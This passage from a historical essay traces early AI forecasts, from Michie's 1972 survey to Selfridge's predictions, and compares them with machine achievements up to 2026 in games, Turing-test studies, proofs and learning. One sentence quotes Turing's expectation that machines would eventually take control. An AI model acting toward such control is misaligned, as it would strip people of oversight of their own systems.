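A survey is a better guide to what researchers generally believed, because it includes people who would never have volunteered a forecast. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, the British researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years (the total is 101% because of rounding). The first two groups' forecasts were too early, since no machine in 1992 or 2022 could do everything an intelligent adult can.

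Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer to Michie's questionnaire was 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. She warns that the questionnaire was crude and seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 35 may have ticked 50. Still, 63 people answered it, while the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used has only 11 other forecasts from before 1980.

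The survey also gives some idea of how optimistic Selfridge was. The year 1997 was 25 years away in 1972, and the share of respondents who expected human-level AI by then must lie between 27% and 59%, probably nearer 27%. If Selfridge meant human-level AI, he was more hopeful than most of them, though many agreed with him. It seems likely that he meant something less, in which case more of them would have agreed. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because the respondents had seen twelve more years of slow progress.

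Muehlhauser concluded that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the most famous quotations exaggerate it. His best example is an unreliable quotation in *Life* magazine, in which Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers complained that Darrach had made up quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about.

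Muehlhauser's other main example is less convincing. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those that involve rough ground or dealing with others face to face. But even if machines could do every job better than people, people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. Simon may therefore have meant his forecast literally.

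The published record probably makes the early field look more confident than it was, because most early papers contain no prediction about the pace of progress. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write their views down. Television producers looking for a memorable quote similarly favour people like Selfridge.

### How people have used the clip

The fourth episode of the 1992 series *The Machine That Changed the World* almost certainly reused the CBS footage. COIT lists Wiesner, Selfridge and Shannon among the episode's key people, but not among the seven people interviewed for it. All three had appeared in the CBS programme, so the obvious explanation is that the episode showed old film of them. This also makes it more likely that Selfridge is the speaker in the episode who was "convinced that machines could think".

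The 1992 episode presented the early confidence as a mistake. COIT's outline of the episode's themes includes the "underestimation of the difficulty" of AI and a "history of fascinating failures", though the episode ends with neural networks that had begun to learn useful things. It was too early to judge Selfridge's forecast, because its deadline had not passed by 1992 on any of the three readings.

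Later users of the footage have been kinder to Selfridge, or less interested in whether he was right. In 2016 Boing Boing posted an excerpt with the same three men as a "timely look back" at how scientists had talked about machine intelligence. The post focused more on the harm that badly made AI might already be doing, and it presented the clip neither as overconfidence nor as foresight. When *Fast Company* ran its article in 2019, harrymcc called the programme "surprisingly relevant" to the problems of the day, which praises the foresight of the programme as a whole but not Selfridge's deadline.

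Some readers who replied on Slashdot were much less impressed. One joked that AI is always five years away, and was in 1960 too. Another wrote that there was not much to show for it after sixty years. A third quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim.

The spread of chatbots and image generators has since changed which parts of the programme seem interesting. The Computer History Museum now shows the Western under the title "Generative AI: 1960's-Style", which makes its programmers look like pioneers. Lint Trap of History uses the film to persuade students that AI "didn't just arrive yesterday", a point that does not depend on whether anyone's forecast was right. The podcast *The Last Invention* comes closest to treating the optimists of 1960 as prophets. The quotations selected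 in StationLM's *The Last Invention* include Turing's expectation that machines would eventually take control, Good's expectation that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, and the news that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

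## What machines could do by 2008 and by 2026

When Selfridge died in December 2008, computers played chess and checkers better than any person, but each program had one narrow skill. In 2026, a single AI model can write software, pass for a person in a short conversation and help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. It is less clear whether such a model learns from its own experience, the ability Selfridge cared about most.

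### Doing people's tasks

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, after losing to him 4–2 the year before. According to IBM's paper *Deep Blue*, the machine evaluated 200 million positions a second. The first program to play regular chess credibly, written at MIT in 1962, evaluated 1,100 a second. IBM's team also took advice from grandmasters and improved how the machine judged positions, but a computer that evaluates 180,000 times as many positions as the 1962 program doesn't need to judge each one very well.

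Researchers at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007, proving that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game, finding and storing the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. Other programs then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions with a stored result. Unlike Samuel's program, a computer that follows this proof cannot lose. But it doesn't get better with practice as Samuel's did, and in that respect it is more like Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies.

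By then people could also buy software that took dictation, which Selfridge had given in 1958 as an example of something many had tried and failed to build. In 2007 six robot cars finished a race through mock city streets. Computers therefore passed the task test many times in Selfridge's lifetime, but each task had a different program. For example, the dictation software couldn't play checkers, and the checkers program couldn't answer questions about its moves.

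The main change since then is that a single program can do many kinds of task. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and is then trained to follow instructions and solve problems. The same model can translate a letter, explain a tax form and find the fault in a piece of software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. An employer would want a person to succeed more often than that. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, mostly for software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks whose answers can be checked.

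### Passing for a person

Less than two months before Selfridge died, the University of Reading hosted the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's imitation game. The winning program, Elbot, convinced three of the 12 judges (25%) that they might be texting with a person, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award*. Science 2.0 reported that all the finalists fooled at least one judge. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*, confirmed from the results of the final that no machine reached the 30% Turing had forecast for the end of the century. They also noted that Turing later extended his forecast, saying that a machine would need at least a hundred years.

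If one more judge had chosen Elbot, it would have scored 33%, and newspapers would have announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Twelve judges are too few to support a conclusion either way.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much larger and better controlled test in 2025. The interrogators were students and paid online volunteers. Each held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. An interrogator who can't tell the two apart will mistake the machine for the person half the time.

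| Machine | Share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of young person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the role | 21% |

GPT-4.5 passed the imitation test on these terms, and interrogators identified the human less often than they would have by chance. It passed only when given a role to play, but this hardly counts against it, because Turing expected the machine to act a part.

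ELIZA's score is a reason to be cautious about the older results. It works mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions, yet it did about as well in 2025 as Elbot had in 2008. The two contests are not strictly comparable, but a score in the twenties seems to reflect the interrogators more than the machines, and Turing's 30% is not far above that. The 73% is much more impressive, but it comes from five-minute conversations with people who had no special skill at catching machines. An expert with several hours would be harder to fool.

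### Producing something new

The best evidence on the novelty test in Selfridge's lifetime came from algebra. In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington showed that three equations are enough to generate Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins soon suggested replacing the third with a simpler one:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If n means "not" and + means "or", this is true of ordinary logic. Neither man could prove that every system that obeys the new equations must be a Boolean algebra. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students also tried to prove it.

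A program called EQP found the proof on 10 October 1996, after a search of about eight days. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes how the search built on work by Steve Winker, who had shown in the early 1980s that it would be enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) equals n(C). EQP assumed that no such pair exists and derived consequences until it reached a contradiction. McCune then used a second program to produce a more detailed proof. He checked that proof with a third program, which was simple enough for a person to inspect.

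Hurd (2004), in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, called EQP's proof of the conjecture the first checkable computer proof of a theorem that "real mathematicians had failed on". The sceptic in the programme had asked for "genuinely new things", and it is hard to see how he could have denied that this proof was one. Winker had supplied the statement to prove, but EQP found the steps itself. However, EQP could only work on equations of this kind, and people had chosen the rules that kept its search manageable.

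In 2026 results like this became common, including on far more famous problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two counts, here about 130, never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million.

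Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Community members confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the reasoning, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

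Alpöge guided the search for months, so it is fair to ask how much of this was Claude's work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, he adds that he has heard of no new technique or concept in the proof.

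Other results from the same autumn are harder to credit to a human partner. In October OpenAI released more than 370 solutions to open problems, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, reports her first reactions, which were that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It is odd that a system could prove the conjecture but not explain the proof to leading experts. Still, her reaction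 is strong evidence that the proof is new, because she could not have found the construction so strange if the model had copied it from the literature.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, a similar quantity. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower limits on the number of operations required, so neither company can simply have repeated the other's argument.

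Since 2021, critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine the text they have seen. Aaronson (2026) mocks the phrase in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also observes that several AI results have had to be retracted, but none that had been checked in Lean. The models evidently produce plausible new errors as well as new theorems, and a checker is needed to tell them apart.

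### Learning from experience

By 2008 machine learning was an ordinary part of computing, used to filter spam and recommend films. It had also solved the problem Pandemonium left open, which was how a machine could find good features for itself. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits without giving it any features. After each mistake the computer calculated how much every weight, down to the lowest layer, had contributed to the error, and adjusted them all slightly. The lower layers came to detect useful strokes and edges because doing so reduced the network's errors. By 1998 a network of this kind misread fewer than one digit in a hundred, and banks were using the method to read several million cheques a day.

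This is very close to what Selfridge had wanted in 1958, but he was not satisfied. In 1996 he said that most of the field's problems had turned out much harder than he and his colleagues had expected. Ten years later, when Husbands asked why interest in learning had faded in the late 1960s and the 1970s, Selfridge said people had thought it was too hard. Instead they built expert systems, programs that were full of rules taken from specialists and left all the learning to people.

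By 2006 Selfridge thought that programs lacked purpose even more than they lacked learning. A person who has hurt his right hand picks up his coffee with the left because he wants the coffee, and finding the cup and moving the arm are smaller purposes that serve that one. Selfridge said that parents can encourage a child, but a program doesn't care. He granted that a program built to win games has a goal of sorts, but called this "only the beginning". He also criticised the learning methods of the day for relying on a single measure of success. He thought AI would one day have a reward structure that let it learn in more sophisticated ways, and that then "we won't so much programme our systems as educate them". He expected this to work spectacularly well, but wondered whether he would live long enough to get his own ideas into shape, and he died two and a half years later.

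Part of this has since come true. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers have it attempt many problems and strengthen whatever leads to good answers. This is roughly what Selfridge meant by a reward structure. Models working on long tasks also divide a goal into smaller ones and try another way when the first fails, much like the man with the injured hand. This behavior does not show whether they care about the result.

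Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, but it can still learn within a conversation. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI tested GPT-3, an early large model, on trivia questions. It answered 64% correctly without examples and 71% after seeing some questions with their answers, without any change to its weights. In the same way, a user can teach a current model the rules of an invented game and correct its play. The model doesn't keep what it learned for the next conversation unless the software saves notes and shows them to it again.

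A language model that keeps notes is rather like H.M., the patient who could follow an argument but formed almost no new memories, if he had been given a good diary. The notes help a great deal. A model that reads about yesterday's mistakes may well do the task better the second time, which Selfridge said in 2006 that computers hardly ever did. But notes are a poor substitute for the skill a person gains from a year on the job. Developers can train a model's successor on records of its work, but the improvement then appears months later, in a new version that people decided to make. Language models pass the learning test easily during training, but only partly once they are in use.

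### The dispute over whether they think

Some of the disagreement in 2026 is about what the systems can do, so more evidence could settle it. Marcus's objections are mostly of this kind. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he describes as an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The proof relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. He argues that biology and business have nothing similar, so success in mathematics is little evidence of what the systems can do in those fields.

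The comparison with Deep Blue is unfair in one way, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models were already doing many other kinds of work before they proved anything important. But Marcus is right that models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers, and METR's figure of 27 hours also comes from such tasks. If models start producing results of the same quality in fields without a checker, he will clearly have been wrong.

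In the boldest case on the other side, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They ask us to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they do, without looking inside their heads. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad and solving doctorate-level problems in several subjects; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because few people ever achieve it. Writing months before the proofs of the autumn, they held that the best models had reached the first two levels.

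One critic replied that the comparison is lopsided. Our concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, which we do not fully understand, whereas we built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. The critic concluded that we need not guess how the models work from their behaviour. This is a good reason to look inside the models, but a weaker reason to deny that they think, since a complete account of how nerve cells work would not show that people don't think. "Predicting text" describes what a model does at each step and how it learned to do it, but not what calculations it performs to make a good prediction.

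Other disputes are largely about words. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do. Someone deeply impressed by the models can agree, since aeroplanes fly but not as birds do. The difference matters in practice because a machine that reaches the right answer in an unfamiliar way may also fail where people don't expect it to. Mitchell wants better ways of measuring what machines can do.

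De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so a file that nobody understands is not really a proof. Their argument doesn't depend on finding a mistake in Alpöge's code, and the Lean community could accept their definition without withdrawing its certificate. Aaronson shares part of their concern. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will take years.

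A deeper disagreement is over whether thinking requires experience. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses Block's distinction between two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is what it feels like to be somebody. Access consciousness only means that information in one part of a mind is available to the others, and a machine could have this without feeling anything. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need only access consciousness, which current models can have. He leaves open whether these models feel anything.

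Someone who agrees with Searle will say that Masley's view leaves out what is essential to understanding. But the view fits much of ordinary mental life. People recognise a letter, or find the word they were looking for, without being aware of how they did it. They are aware of the letter once they have recognised it, however, and we cannot tell from the proofs or the conversations whether a machine is aware of anything.
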